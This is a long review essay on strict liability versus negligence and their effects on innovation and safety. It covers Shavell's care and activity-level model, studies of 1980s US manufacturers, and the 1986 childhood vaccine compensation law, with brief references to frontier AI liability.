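# Does strict liability slow innovation or improve safety? The evidence and what it implies for frontier AI

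## Strict liability, negligence and their two opposite effects on innovation

Liability law determines who bears the loss when one party's product or activity injures another. In the United States, most of it is tort law, the largely judge-made state law under which injured people sue for damages. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but also a reason to avoid products that might cause them. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about which effect is stronger. The business scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared this view with the few large-sample studies and concluded that it was too simple. Legislators considering bills on AI liability now face the same question.

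### The rules and the three kinds of defect

Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule in America. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005) notes that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must stay highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Shavell (2018) calls the requirement that it be uncommon a logical error with perverse consequences.

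Product liability is the body of rules covering harm from defective products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of state law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sorts defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. It has a design defect when every unit matches the plan, but a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe" (quoted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*). It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

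Only the rule for manufacturing defects is fully strict. The maker of the cracked bottle pays even if its inspections were faultless. The other definitions depend on the word "reasonable". Twerski and Henderson, the two law professors who drafted this part of the *Restatement*, acknowledge in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that American courts had for thirty years judged designs by weighing risk against usefulness. That is a test of fault, but many of the courts went on calling the result strict liability. To keep those courts' support, the drafters put the classic test for negligence (could the defendant have taken a precaution at acceptable cost?) into plain words and left "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule itself.

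States differ somewhat. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the newer *Restatement*, and a small minority of states judge a design by what engineers know at the time of trial, which can make a manufacturer liable for a risk nobody could have known about at the time of sale. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes product liability as a mix of stricter and more negligence-like standards, which seems the fairest short description.

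Economists have mostly measured the effects of liability in industries where firms' liability exposure changed, rather than in industries that switched from negligence to strict liability. Exposure is what a firm can expect to lose to claims, including legal costs. It changed when insurance premiums rose, Congress barred some lawsuits, or plaintiffs' lawyers went after a new class of defendant. These changes show how firms react when expected liability rises or falls, but they are only indirect evidence of what switching rules would do.

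There are cleaner switches from negligence to strict liability outside the debate on innovation. In the 1910s, nearly every state moved workplace accidents from negligence to workers' compensation, a form of strict liability (Fishback 2006, *The Irony of Reform*). State laws on hazardous waste also differ in whether polluters are strictly liable. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini 2001) used those differences and found that strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe, but only when the analysis treated a state's choice of law and its pollution record as influencing each other. The effect also varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialized in risky work because they could not have paid large damages anyway (the "judgment-proof" problem).

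### Care and the level of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) derives the basic theoretical result by separating the decision about how carefully to carry on an activity from the decision about how much of it to do.

Considering care alone, strict liability and negligence have the same effect if courts set the standard of reasonable care at the best level. Let x be spending on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident causes. The best level of care, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both precautions and harm, and so chooses x*. Under negligence with the standard set at x*, an injurer who meets the standard pays only x*. One who spends less must also pay for accidents, which brings the expected total to at least x* + p(x*)h, and one who spends more gets no further reduction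 in liability. The injurer therefore chooses x* again.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of an activity they lead people to do. Suppose someone does the activity z times, for a total benefit of b(z). The best z is where the benefit of doing it once more equals the full cost, x* + p(x*)h, which is the cost of taking care plus the expected harm that remains. Under strict liability, the injurer bears this full cost. Under negligence, a careful injurer bears only x* and the victims bear p(x*)h, so the injurer does too much of the activity. Shavell gives the example of a driver who obeys every traffic rule but still drives on a whim, because the driver doesn't have to pay for the extra risk to pedestrians.

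For a company with one product, choosing the level of activity can mean deciding whether to sell the product at all. In a hypothetical case, a product earns its maker $7m a year before safety costs and claims. It has a 3% chance each year of causing a $500m accident, and a precaution costing $4m a year cuts that chance to 1%.

| Maker's choice | Expected harm | Profit with no liability | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability | Net value to society |
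|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell without the precaution | $15m | $7m | −$8m | −$8m | −$8m |
| Sell with the precaution | $5m | $3m | $3m | −$2m | −$2m |
| Do not sell | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The precaution is worth taking because it costs $4m and prevents $10m of expected harm. With no liability, the maker skips it. Under either liability rule, selling without it would bring heavy losses. Under negligence, the maker takes the precaution, sells the product and earns $3m, while strangers bear $5m of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the maker would have to pay for that harm and would lose $2m, so it withdraws.

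On these figures, withdrawal is also right for society, because the product costs $9m in precautions and accidents but produces only $7m of value. Withdrawal would be wrong if the product also brought other people more than $2m in benefits that the maker cannot charge for. For example, some buyers might have paid more than the price, and rivals might learn from the design. Much of the disagreement over strict liability for new technologies is about how large these benefits are.

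American design law does little to close the gap. Courts compare a product with a safer version of the same product. Twerski and Henderson write that courts have never held a whole category of product defective because its total risks outweigh its total usefulness. If no reasonable design is safer than the one with the $4m precaution, a design claim should fail, leaving the victims to bear the $5m loss.

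The case for strict liability also depends on who the victims are, and is strongest when they are outsiders or badly informed buyers. In Shavell's taxi example, the victims are pedestrians, who have no say in the fare. Under negligence, the fare doesn't cover accidents that happen despite reasonable care, so people take too many taxis. In his restaurant example, the victims are the customers. If they know the risk, they take it into account when deciding how often to eat out, and negligence leads to the right number of meals. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often, and strict liability corrects this by including the cost of accidents in the price of a meal.

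The case for strict liability is weaker where victims can do much to protect themselves. Even if the rule denies compensation to careless victims, it gives careful ones no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to the danger. Shavell proved that no rule based only on care and harm leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, and described the choice of rule as one of picking "the lesser of two evils".

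### A tax on risk and a reward for safety

Withdrawal is what opponents of strict liability fear. But the same rule also changes which products are worth inventing, and Galasso and Luo reduce the point to a short formula. Each technology has an expected profit b and a probability r of injuring someone. An injury costs the firm H on average in lawsuits, lost staff time and damaged reputation, so the technology is worth b − rH. A firm that sells an old technology (O) decides how hard to work on a new one (N). Under their assumptions about research costs, its effort equals

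(bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H.

If the new technology is riskier than the old, the second bracket is negative and a rise in H reduces research; if it is safer, the bracket is positive and research increases. Liability therefore acts like a tax on riskier new technologies and raises the return on safer ones. It matters most for marginal projects, because a firm will develop a hugely profitable product at any reasonable level of H but may drop a modest improvement that carries a new hazard.

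Suppose an engineer invents a safety device for the product that strict liability drove off the market. The device costs $1m a year and cuts the remaining chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%, so expected harm falls from $5m to $1m. Under strict liability, the maker would now earn $1m ($7m less $5m of precautions and $1m of expected damages) and could return to the market. Under negligence, the maker already meets the standard, so until courts come to expect the device, fitting it would only lower profit from $3m to $2m, and all the benefit would go to strangers. Shavell makes the general point that strict liability gives makers a reason to consider every precaution, including those a court cannot observe or evaluate, whereas negligence gives them a reason to consider only the ones in the standard. This seems a considerable advantage of strict liability for a technology whose best precautions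 nobody has invented yet.

In Shavell's model, a firm that stays in business takes every precaution that pays for itself, however thin its profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) drops that assumption for companies that supply AI models to other businesses. In its model, liability on the supplier raises safety spending directly, by making accidents more expensive, and lowers it indirectly, by reducing the profits that fund safety work. The direct effect is larger when investment can remove most of the accident costs, and the indirect effect is larger when much of the cost remains however much anyone spends. Which model fits better depends on whether a company short of cash can raise money for safety work that would pay for itself.

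### Uncertain courts and uncertain awards

The analysis so far assumes that courts measure care perfectly and award damages equal to the harm. A careful firm would then never pay damages under negligence, so doubling them would not change its behavior. Real firms do react to the size of awards, which suggests that courts sometimes hold careful firms liable.

If courts wrongly find the careful maker in the example negligent after half of its accidents, it expects to pay $2.5m a year and its profit drops from $3m to $0.5m. Above an error rate of 60% it withdraws, just as it would under strict liability. If punitive damages, which are meant to punish as well as compensate, triple the amount it pays, an error rate of 20% eliminates the profit. Defendants also pay legal costs, even when they win. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar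 that reaches a victim. A negligence rule with erratic courts and large awards can therefore burden a careful firm as much as strict liability does, or more.

Uncertainty about the legal standard can also lead firms to take too little care or too much. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied a firm that cannot tell in advance what standard of care a court will apply. Because the firm may escape liability for harm it causes, precautions save it less than they save society, which pushes it to take too little care. But each extra precaution also improves its chance of meeting the standard and owing nothing, which pushes it to take too much. This second effect grows with the expected harm that a firm just short of the standard would have to pay for. Strict liability removes the uncertainty about the standard, since the court must establish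 the harm and its cause but need not decide the proper level of care, though the size of the award remains as uncertain as before.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that court errors that scare off a careful firm are bad for society when the firm's activity is worth more to society than to the firm. Their examples are a drug whose inventor collects only part of its value and a nuclear plant that makes a country less dependent on imported energy. In the invented example, a mistaken verdict that drives out the product leaves society $2m a year better off if nobody else benefits from the product, but $3m a year worse off if others gain $5m a year from it. They propose that a regulator classify designs as safe or unsafe beforehand, and that firms that comply pay lower damages, or none where the social benefits are high enough.

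A firm may also be averse to risk. A 1% chance each year of a $500m bill costs the same on average as a certain $5m a year, but many companies would much prefer the certain bill. Liability insurance lets them exchange one for the other, and in Shavell's analysis this largely removes the objection that strict liability loads risk onto firms. But insurance is least likely to be available for new technologies, because insurers have few past claims from which to set a price.

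### Measuring innovation and safety

In theory, liability could either increase or reduce innovation overall, so the question has to be settled with evidence. Researchers have no direct measure of innovation, so they count things associated with it.

Research and development spending is a measure of innovation that is available early and in dollars, but it doesn't separate work on a safer valve from work on a new engine, or show whether either succeeded. Patents describe inventions in enough detail to sort them by technology, but many patented inventions never become products, and plenty of safety work, such as better testing, is never patented. Clinical trials show which drugs and vaccines a company takes seriously enough to test on people. They exist only in medicine, and they miss every project that a company's lawyers stopped before the first patient. Product launches are the closest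 measure of what the public receives, but they come years after the decisions that led to them, and a raw count treats a trivial revision the same as a breakthrough.

Measures of innovation can disagree. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that medical device launches fell during lawsuits but patenting did not slow, so a study that measured only patents would have found no effect. An older study, which Galasso and Luo cite elsewhere, found that stricter environmental rules raised research spending but did not necessarily raise the number of successful patent applications.

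Safety is no easier to measure. Accident counts need a denominator, such as hours flown, because fewer accidents may only mean that people use the product less. Rare disasters also barely show up in these counts. In the invented example, a hundred careless makers would average three accidents a year and a hundred careful makers would average one. But in about 22% of years, the careful group would, by chance, have at least as many accidents as the careless group.

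Injury reports are more common, but they depend on who has a reason to report. Workers' compensation changed the incentive to report as well as the liability rule. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *A Prelude to the Welfare State*, warn that employers' reports of nonfatal accidents under the two systems are extremely hard to compare. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in America, ran a separate, non-public reporting system for 100 product categories, so counts from the public database would have missed the injuries reported there.

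Even with a good measure, researchers have to estimate what would have happened anyway, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that two groups of companies make different kinds of device, and each group files 100 patents a year. Lawsuits then hit one group, which files 90 the next year, while the other files 120. A before-and-after comparison puts the loss at 10 patents. But the other group's filings rose by 20, so the better estimate is 30. The method depends on the assumption that, without the lawsuits, both groups' filings would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

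Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, show how many checks a careful comparison needs. They compared patents on medical implants with patents on other medical devices before and after 1990, when lawsuits began to frighten the suppliers of implant materials, and found no difference in the earlier trends. To test whether patients had simply lost interest in implants, they added a comparison with foreign implant makers, who faced the same patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. They also repeated the analysis with FDA approvals in place of patents. Finally, they checked whether companies had moved engineers from implants to other devices, which would inflate the estimate because each project moved lowers one group's patent count and raises the other's. They judged this effect small.

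A federal law that covers a whole industry at once is harder to study this way because it leaves no unaffected firms in the industry. Researchers have to use a related product or another country as the comparison instead, and the reliability of the estimate depends on how similar that comparison is to the industry the law covers.

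## American manufacturers in the 1980s: research spending and product safety

In a study of more than 100 industries across the major trading nations, Porter called for "a systematic overhaul" of American product liability. He was writing at the end of a decade in which manufacturers had faced sharp rises in lawsuits and insurance costs. Viscusi and Born (1994) report in *The National Implications of Liability Reforms* that injured people brought 6,876 product liability cases in the federal courts in 1980 and 7,677 in 1984. The number then jumped to 12,507 in 1985 and reached 16,166 in 1988. Premiums for general liability cover tripled to $19.1bn between 1978 and 1988, and the economist Kip Viscusi notes in *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics* that almost all of the rise came between 1984 and 1986.

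Federal product suits grew by 400% between 1977 and 1987, but products had not become more dangerous, and the overall accident rate fell by 20%. Many of the suits concerned harm from long ago. Asbestos cases rose from 2% of federal product litigation in 1975 to 61% in 1989, and Viscusi points out that the companies involved could not have anticipated the extent of the risk or the likely cost of the lawsuits. Porter therefore had good reason to call the system uncertain, but the number of lawsuits does not show whether that uncertainty held back innovation.

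### Surveys and case studies

In *The Liability Maze* (1991), Peter Huber and Robert Litan collected specialists' studies of how liability affected innovation and safety in five sectors where the editors thought it would matter most. The contributors relied mainly on surveys and historical case studies. According to Galasso and Luo, they were far from a consensus and agreed only that there was little systematic data.

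In 1987 the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder interviewed 101 senior executives from the largest public companies in America. Over half said their companies had added safety features because of liability, and over half said they had increased research and development (R&D) spending because of it. But about a fifth said they had decided against introducing new products. Geistfeld (1997), in a review of the economics of product liability, considers this probably the most reliable of the business surveys, because most of the people approached agreed to take part.

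Two surveys by the Conference Board, a business research group, drew few replies and contradicted each other. In 1987, risk managers reported that product liability had little effect on their businesses, but a year later chief executives reported the opposite (Jones and Hunziker, 1994, *Overview and Perspectives*, the introduction to a National Academy of Engineering volume). Many companies wanted limits on lawsuits at the time, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat. That bias would not explain why so many of them said liability had led to safety features.

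Jones and Hunziker also report that car engineers said they felt constrained about discussing or making design changes, including safety improvements, because a plaintiff's lawyer could present the new design as an admission that the old one was deficient. A company in that position may leave a known weakness unfixed, a problem that simple models of liability leave out. The volume's evidence is anecdotal, though, and doesn't show how often this happened.

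The burden of liability also varied widely between products. Defenders of the system argued that liability added less than 1% to retail prices on average, so it was unlikely to have caused America's troubles with foreign competition. But Viscusi puts it at 15 to 25% of the cost of a ladder. If the effect of liability depends on the size of the burden, it could be harmless or even helpful in most industries and severe in a few.

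### Liability costs and research budgets

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) tested for that pattern using data on large American manufacturers in several industries between 1980 and 1984. It compared liability exposure, measured as the expected cost of liability insurance relative to sales, with R&D intensity (research spending relative to a firm's size) and the introduction of new products.

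Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low or moderate, but the effect turned negative when they were very high. At the sample mean, liability costs raised R&D intensity by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%.

The turning point is easy to misread. The simplest curve of this shape is

R = R₀ + aL − bL²,

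where L is liability cost as a share of sales, R is research spending as a share of sales, R₀ is what the firm would spend on research with no liability, and a and b are positive constants. Research peaks at L = a/2b, and any further liability reduces it. But research does not fall below R₀ until L = a/b, which is twice as far out. Suppose that a firm with no liability spends 2% of its sales on research, and that research peaks at 2.5% when liability costs 1% of sales. If liability rises to 1.5% of sales, research slips to about 2.4%. Only when liability passes 2% of sales does the firm do less research than it would have done with no liability at all.

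According to Geistfeld, Viscusi and Moore found ten industry groups at or near the peak of the curve in the mid-1980s, where a further increase in liability would have brought no more research and would probably have reduced it. Liability had not necessarily held back innovation in these industries, because if the curve describes cause and effect, an industry at the peak does more research than it would with no liability. The greater concern is that the sample ended just as premiums began to rise sharply, so some of these industries may well have passed the peak in 1985 and 1986.

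Liability was linked more strongly to product research than to process research, which looks for better ways to make an existing product. Viscusi and Moore connect this with the growing importance of claims over defective designs. Better quality control reduces manufacturing defects, but it doesn't protect a company from a finding that the design itself is defective, which puts the whole product line at risk. The company needs a different design, which comes from product research.

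Geistfeld compares this response to liability with how firms respond to a labor shortage, when rising wages lead them to look harder for labor-saving machines.

### Cause and effect

The 15% figure rests on a correlation. As Galasso and Luo note, the data are cross-sectional, meaning Viscusi and Moore compared firms with different liability costs and did not follow firms through a change in the law. The correlation could also arise because research affects liability costs.

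Viscusi and Moore had found signs of this in a chapter for *The Liability Maze*. Industries with rapid technological change or many patents had high liability costs relative to sales, and industries whose firms had introduced no new products had lower bodily injury costs. Viscusi takes this as evidence that courts dislike novel technology. Insurers may have disliked it too. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed actuaries and underwriters in 1993 and found that insurers charge more when they are unsure how likely or how large a loss will be. On either explanation, firms that do more research end up with higher liability costs, so a comparison between firms would show a positive link between research and liability costs even if liability had never prompted any research.

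The contrast between product and process research doesn't rule out reverse causation. Reverse causation would produce the same contrast, because new products worry insurers and juries while new factory methods mostly don't.

Liability may not be the cause of the downturn in research at high liability costs. Ladder makers, for example, face heavy liability costs but would probably do little research under any legal system. If many of the industries with very high liability costs sell old, simple and dangerous products, their research spending would be low even if liability had no effect on it.

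Insurance costs are also an incomplete measure of exposure. Large firms often pay claims out of their own funds, and George Priest estimates that this self-insurance grew from 4.9% of firms' liability costs in 1970 to 51.7% in 1979, just before the sample begins. Viscusi (1991), in *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis*, adds that the market for product liability insurance was shrinking in the early 1980s, which hid much of the growth in costs. If the firms that insured themselves also had the largest research budgets, some heavily exposed firms looked lightly exposed, and the estimate of 15% is too low.

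Timing makes the measure even less precise. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explained in 1991 that a product liability policy typically lasts a year but that claims against it arrive for several years. Insurers may raise prices because earlier claims were worse than expected or because their investments did badly. A company's premium in 1983 could therefore reflect its insurer's investment returns as well as the danger of its products.

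Even if liability reliably raised research spending, that would not show that the money produced anything useful. Viscusi and Moore offer some evidence that it did, since they found that new product launches also rose with liability when liability was at ordinary levels. But new products are not necessarily safer, and Viscusi warns that buyers may not have valued the safety improvements enough to pay for them.

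Later writers have drawn opposite lessons from the study. Galasso and Luo treat it as evidence that liability promotes innovation on average. Viscusi (2012), in a review titled *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, stresses the harm at the highest liability costs and says that neither of the two firm-level studies supported the textbook view that higher liability costs bring safer products. He also accepts that low and moderate costs encourage research and new products, so the two readings differ mainly in which part of the curve they emphasize. The average firm is the right test of Porter's claim, which was about American industry in general. The effects at the highest costs matter more for a rule that would expose a few companies to enormous liability claims, but the evidence is thinnest there.

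On balance, the study counts against Porter's general claim without disproving it. At ordinary levels of liability, the correlation is the opposite of what his claim implies, and the executives who told Egon Zehnder that liability had raised their research spending were describing cause and effect directly. But reverse causation could hide a modest chilling effect, and the exact figure of 15% doesn't deserve much weight.

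### Accident rates

If liability pushes companies toward safer designs, fewer people should get hurt, but long-run trends are little help in testing this. American motor-vehicle deaths fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008, and death rates from accidents of all kinds have been falling for more than a century. Courts adopted strict product liability only in the 1960s, so most of the decline must have other causes, and liability's effect, if any, is hard to isolate.

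Several researchers tried to measure liability's effect on product safety. Priest compared the growth of product litigation with death rates and with emergency-room visits for injuries involving products, and found no effect. Geistfeld explains that this proves little because the data include injuries from both sound and defective products, and liability should reduce only the latter. As people grow richer and buy more power tools, injuries can rise even while each tool gets safer.

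John Graham also found no effect of liability on deaths in passenger cars. He measured liability by counting published court decisions about how well cars protect people in crashes. But most lawsuits settle before trial. If a strong liability rule led every manufacturer to settle and build safer cars, there would be few published decisions, and the rule would look weak in Graham's data. Federal design rules were also pushing all car makers toward a common standard.

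Richard Higgins (1978) studied fatal accidents at home before and after state courts dropped the rule that an injured person could sue only the seller they had dealt with directly. Dropping the rule was associated with fewer deaths in states with low levels of schooling and more deaths in states with high levels. This partly fits the theory that liability helps most where buyers know least about risks. However, the old rule already had so many exceptions that dropping it may not have changed much.

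By contrast, *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, 2007) links state laws that limited lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 to fewer accidental deaths. Viscusi reports that death rates from non-motor-vehicle accidents fell in states that capped damages for pain and suffering or reformed product liability, compared with states that did not. The paper estimates that tort reform overall led to 24,000 fewer deaths over the two decades, or about 1,200 a year. Viscusi concludes: "Reductions in liability costs enhance safety."

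That goes too far as a conclusion about product design. Most manufacturers sell the same product in every state, so a reform in one state does little to change what is sold there. If the reforms did save lives, they probably did so through something that varies from state to state. Medical care is the obvious candidate, because caps on damages for pain and suffering can protect doctors and hospitals as well as manufacturers, and fewer badly injured people will die in a state where more doctors are willing to treat them. This would be a real benefit of limiting liability, but it would be almost no evidence about whether manufacturers make safer products when they expect to pay for injuries.

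Viscusi's own test of punitive damages has the same weakness. He compared states that allow punitive damages with states that do not, and found no statistically significant deterrent effect on chemical accidents, toxic releases, deaths from medical errors or accidental deaths in general. The result is more informative about chemical plants than about consumer goods, because a plant operates in one state. Even for plants, the comparison group is small because only a handful of states prohibit punitive damages.

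Viscusi uses experiments to support his theory of why liability might fail to improve safety. In one, he asked state judges to choose on a drug company's behalf between two drugs used in medical scans. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on the best estimate, 57% of the judges preferred to market the old one, explaining that a company attracts less blame for a familiar hazard than for a new one.

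In another experiment, mock jurors read about a company that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Although the company had used the federal highway safety agency's method and value for a life, the jurors imposed punitive damages. If real juries behave this way, a careful company has a reason not to write down its risk analysis, and perhaps not to do one. These experiments show how people react to short written cases, without the lawyers, expert witnesses and appeals of a real trial. Still, they make it plausible that large awards penalize companies for some of the behavior that liability is meant to encourage.

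### Markets and regulators as substitutes for liability

Buyers and regulators also give companies reasons to make safe products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that for widely sold products these incentives already secure most of the safety that liability could provide, so liability adds little while its legal costs remain high. Hylton (2013) lists earlier economic critiques of product liability, going back to James Buchanan's *In Defense of Caveat Emptor* (1970), which defends the old rule that the buyer must beware.

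Share prices offer some support for the claim about markets. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product liability lawsuits and found that the companies' shares fell after awards against them, and also when newspapers reported that a suit was pending. Geistfeld notes that the fall in value was larger than the liability, which suggests that investors also expected the company's reputation to suffer. But lawsuits made the bad news public, so part of the market's punishment might disappear without liability.

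John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. Much of the economic dispute depends on how well buyers understand the risks they take. Viscusi thinks people tend to overestimate small risks of death, including those from most dangerous products, and he sees a role for liability or regulation mainly where a hazard is hidden, as with the benzene found in Perrier water in 1990. Geistfeld sides with the legal scholar Howard Latin, who argues that people overestimate only the risks that someone has drawn to their attention. Most buyers have used similar products for years without an accident and so conclude there is nothing to worry about.

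Buyers learn little about a product's safety from experience when accidents are rare. Geistfeld gives the example of a defect that raises the chance of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which a single buyer could take a very long time to notice. Pooling the experience of many buyers helps, but with accidents this rare, chance can still hide the difference. Cancers that appear decades after exposure are even harder to trace to a brand. Even well-informed buyers may not pay for safety if their health insurer covers the injury, because insurers rarely adjust premiums for the products people buy.

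These gaps leave more for regulators to do, which some critics of liability would welcome. Viscusi (1991), in *Product and Occupational Liability*, argues that agencies are better suited than courts to judge whether a design is defective. The argument is strongest for products such as cars, which have detailed federal standards and millions of users. It is much weaker for a new product with no safety record for buyers to consult and no agency that has rules for it. Buyers' caution also does little to protect bystanders such as pedestrians.

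## Childhood vaccines and the US compensation law of 1986

Childhood vaccines are among the most closely regulated products in America. The FDA approves a vaccine only after human trials, and each license covers a specific product and the plant that makes it. In 1986 Congress took most lawsuits over routine childhood vaccines out of the ordinary courts. It did so because companies were leaving the market, not because of a scientific advance. Researchers can therefore study the law's effects by comparing the affected vaccines before and after it passed, and by comparing them with vaccines it didn't cover. The main weakness of this evidence is that the law covered only a handful of vaccines, and all of them at the same time.

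### Lawsuits and departing manufacturers

Most of the trouble concerned the vaccine against whooping cough (pertussis). The version then in use contained whole killed bacteria, and children usually received it with diphtheria and tetanus vaccines in a single shot called DTP. Doctors had long associated the pertussis component with convulsions and other severe neurological illness, but few people sued until the early 1980s. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 1980 and 1984, lawsuits against three DTP makers rose from 4 to 73 and the average claim rose from $10.8m to $46.5m.

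Companies paid far less than plaintiffs demanded. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) puts the total claimed in vaccine lawsuits between 1980 and 1986 at $3.6bn, but the average payment in the first half of the decade was about $420,000 in 2008 dollars. Vaccine makers deciding whether to stay in the business could not count on payments remaining that low, and they were also having difficulty buying liability insurance. By 1986 one company made the polio vaccine, one made the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR), and two made DTP.

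Companies also left for reasons other than lawsuits. In *Vaccine Supply*, Danzon and Pereira (2011) studied all 241 US vaccine licenses granted between 1901 and 2003 and found a large wave of withdrawals between 1977 and 1981, before the DTP suits multiplied. Dow Chemical, Pfizer and Parke-Davis stopped making vaccines completely in those years, and Eli Lilly dropped 14 products. An earlier liability scare may have contributed, because insurance had become expensive and scarce in the mid-1970s. But many of the abandoned products were diphtheria and tetanus vaccines, which already had numerous competitors.

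Danzon and Pereira think vaccine markets tend toward one or two suppliers whatever the liability rule. A vaccine plant is expensive, a batch takes 6 to 18 months to make, and the product soon spoils. Once a company has paid for the plant and the batch, it is better off selling the doses at almost any price than throwing them away. Competitors therefore bid the price down until it no longer covers their fixed costs, and the weaker ones leave. The federal government, a large buyer of childhood vaccines, made this worse until 1993 by giving all its business to the lowest bidder.

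Their statistical results support this account. Each additional competitor selling the same vaccine raised the risk of withdrawal by about 3%, while a vaccine with no competitors had less than half the usual risk. Coverage by the 1986 law had no significant effect on withdrawals, but this is weak evidence because the law covered vaccines that the government recommended for all children. Those recommendations were associated with a 60% lower risk of withdrawal, so the two effects are hard to separate.

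The data cannot isolate the effect of strict liability either. Danzon and Pereira date the adoption of strict product liability to 1966, and withdrawals were much rarer before then. But federal vaccine purchases began in the same year, and Congress had tightened the FDA's rules in 1962.

Competition can explain why four makers became one or two, but not why the last one would leave, since a sole supplier can raise its price. The lawsuits seem a much better explanation for why the last maker would leave, which was the danger Congress had in mind in 1986.

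### What the 1986 Act changed

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act set up a federal compensation program, which opened in October 1988. Anyone hurt by a covered vaccine must apply to the program before suing the manufacturer. Officials of the Court of Federal Claims, called special masters, decide each case. They use a table that lists recognized injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the shot each injury must appear. Applicants whose injuries fit the table do not have to prove that the vaccine caused them, but other applicants do. No applicant has to show that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective.

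The program pays medical costs and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and up to $250,000 for a death. It also pays the lawyers in most failed cases, provided the claim met minimum standards. Applicants who accept an award give up the right to sue the maker. Those who reject the decision can still go to court, but the Act bars some of the usual grounds, including claims that the maker failed to give adequate warnings. The Act also protects makers from liability for unavoidable injuries.

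A tax on each dose pays for all this. Congress first set the rates to match the expected cost of injuries, so the tax was $4.56 on DTP but 6 cents on DT, the same vaccine without the pertussis component. Since the late 1990s the rate has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the tax on MMR is $2.25.

Buyers still paid for vaccine injuries through the tax, although the Act is usually described as relief from liability. A tax equal to expected harm affects the level of activity in the same way as strict liability, because both add the expected harm to the price of each dose. But the tax gives companies less incentive to make vaccines safer. Under strict liability, a company that halves its injuries roughly halves its bill. Under the tax, makers of the same type of vaccine pay the same rate, so a company that makes a safer version saves nothing unless Congress changes the rate.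 The Act therefore replaced unpredictable liability costs, which depended partly on a company's own conduct, with a predictable tax that did not. Studies of the Act measure the effect of this change, which is milder than abolishing liability and leaving victims uncompensated.

The program also delivered compensation more cheaply. Richard Manning's *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994) estimated that before the Act, companies spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient. In its first two decades, according to Philipson and colleagues, the program awarded patients about $2.3bn and paid lawyers about $140m, or 6 cents per dollar awarded. That figure excludes the program's running costs and the cost of any cases that went on to court. The average award was about $1m, more than double the earlier average, although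 the injuries may have differed.

### What happened to prices

Manning estimated the cost of liability by comparing the prices of two vaccines, DTP and DT. They differ only in the pertussis component, which costs very little to make and was the subject of the lawsuits. In 2008 dollars, a dose of DTP cost 76 cents in 1975 and a dose of DT cost 74 cents. The difference stayed about the same until 1982. By 1986 it had reached $14.58, or 96% of the price of DTP.

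Philipson and colleagues extended the comparison to 1995. Excluding the new tax, the price of DTP fell by 34% after the program began, from $11.78 to $7.73, while the price of DT rose slightly. The separate measles and mumps vaccines, which also carried large taxes, fell by 31% and 22%. The oral polio vaccine, with a tax of only 29 cents, did not get cheaper. That prices fell for the vaccines with heavy liability but not for the others is good evidence that lawsuits had been raising them.

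It is less certain how much of the rise came from lawsuits. The $4.56 tax was the government's estimate of the expected cost of injuries from a dose of DTP. It equals about $8.30 in 2008 dollars, well below Manning's $14.58. The difference could be legal costs or a charge for uncertainty, but it could also be market power, since companies had left the market in the meantime. Even in 1995, when most new claims went to the fund, DTP without its tax cost several times as much as DT. Makers may have been setting money aside for older cases, because people vaccinated before the program opened could still go straight to court.

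Buyers also had to pay the tax. Including the tax and adjusted for inflation, the price of a DTP dose was about $20 in 1988 and $14 in 1995, compared with about $15 in 1986, at the height of the lawsuits. The comparison is rough because the prices for the two periods come from different sources, but it suggests that the Act did little to lower the full price below its 1986 peak and mainly made the cost of injuries predictable.

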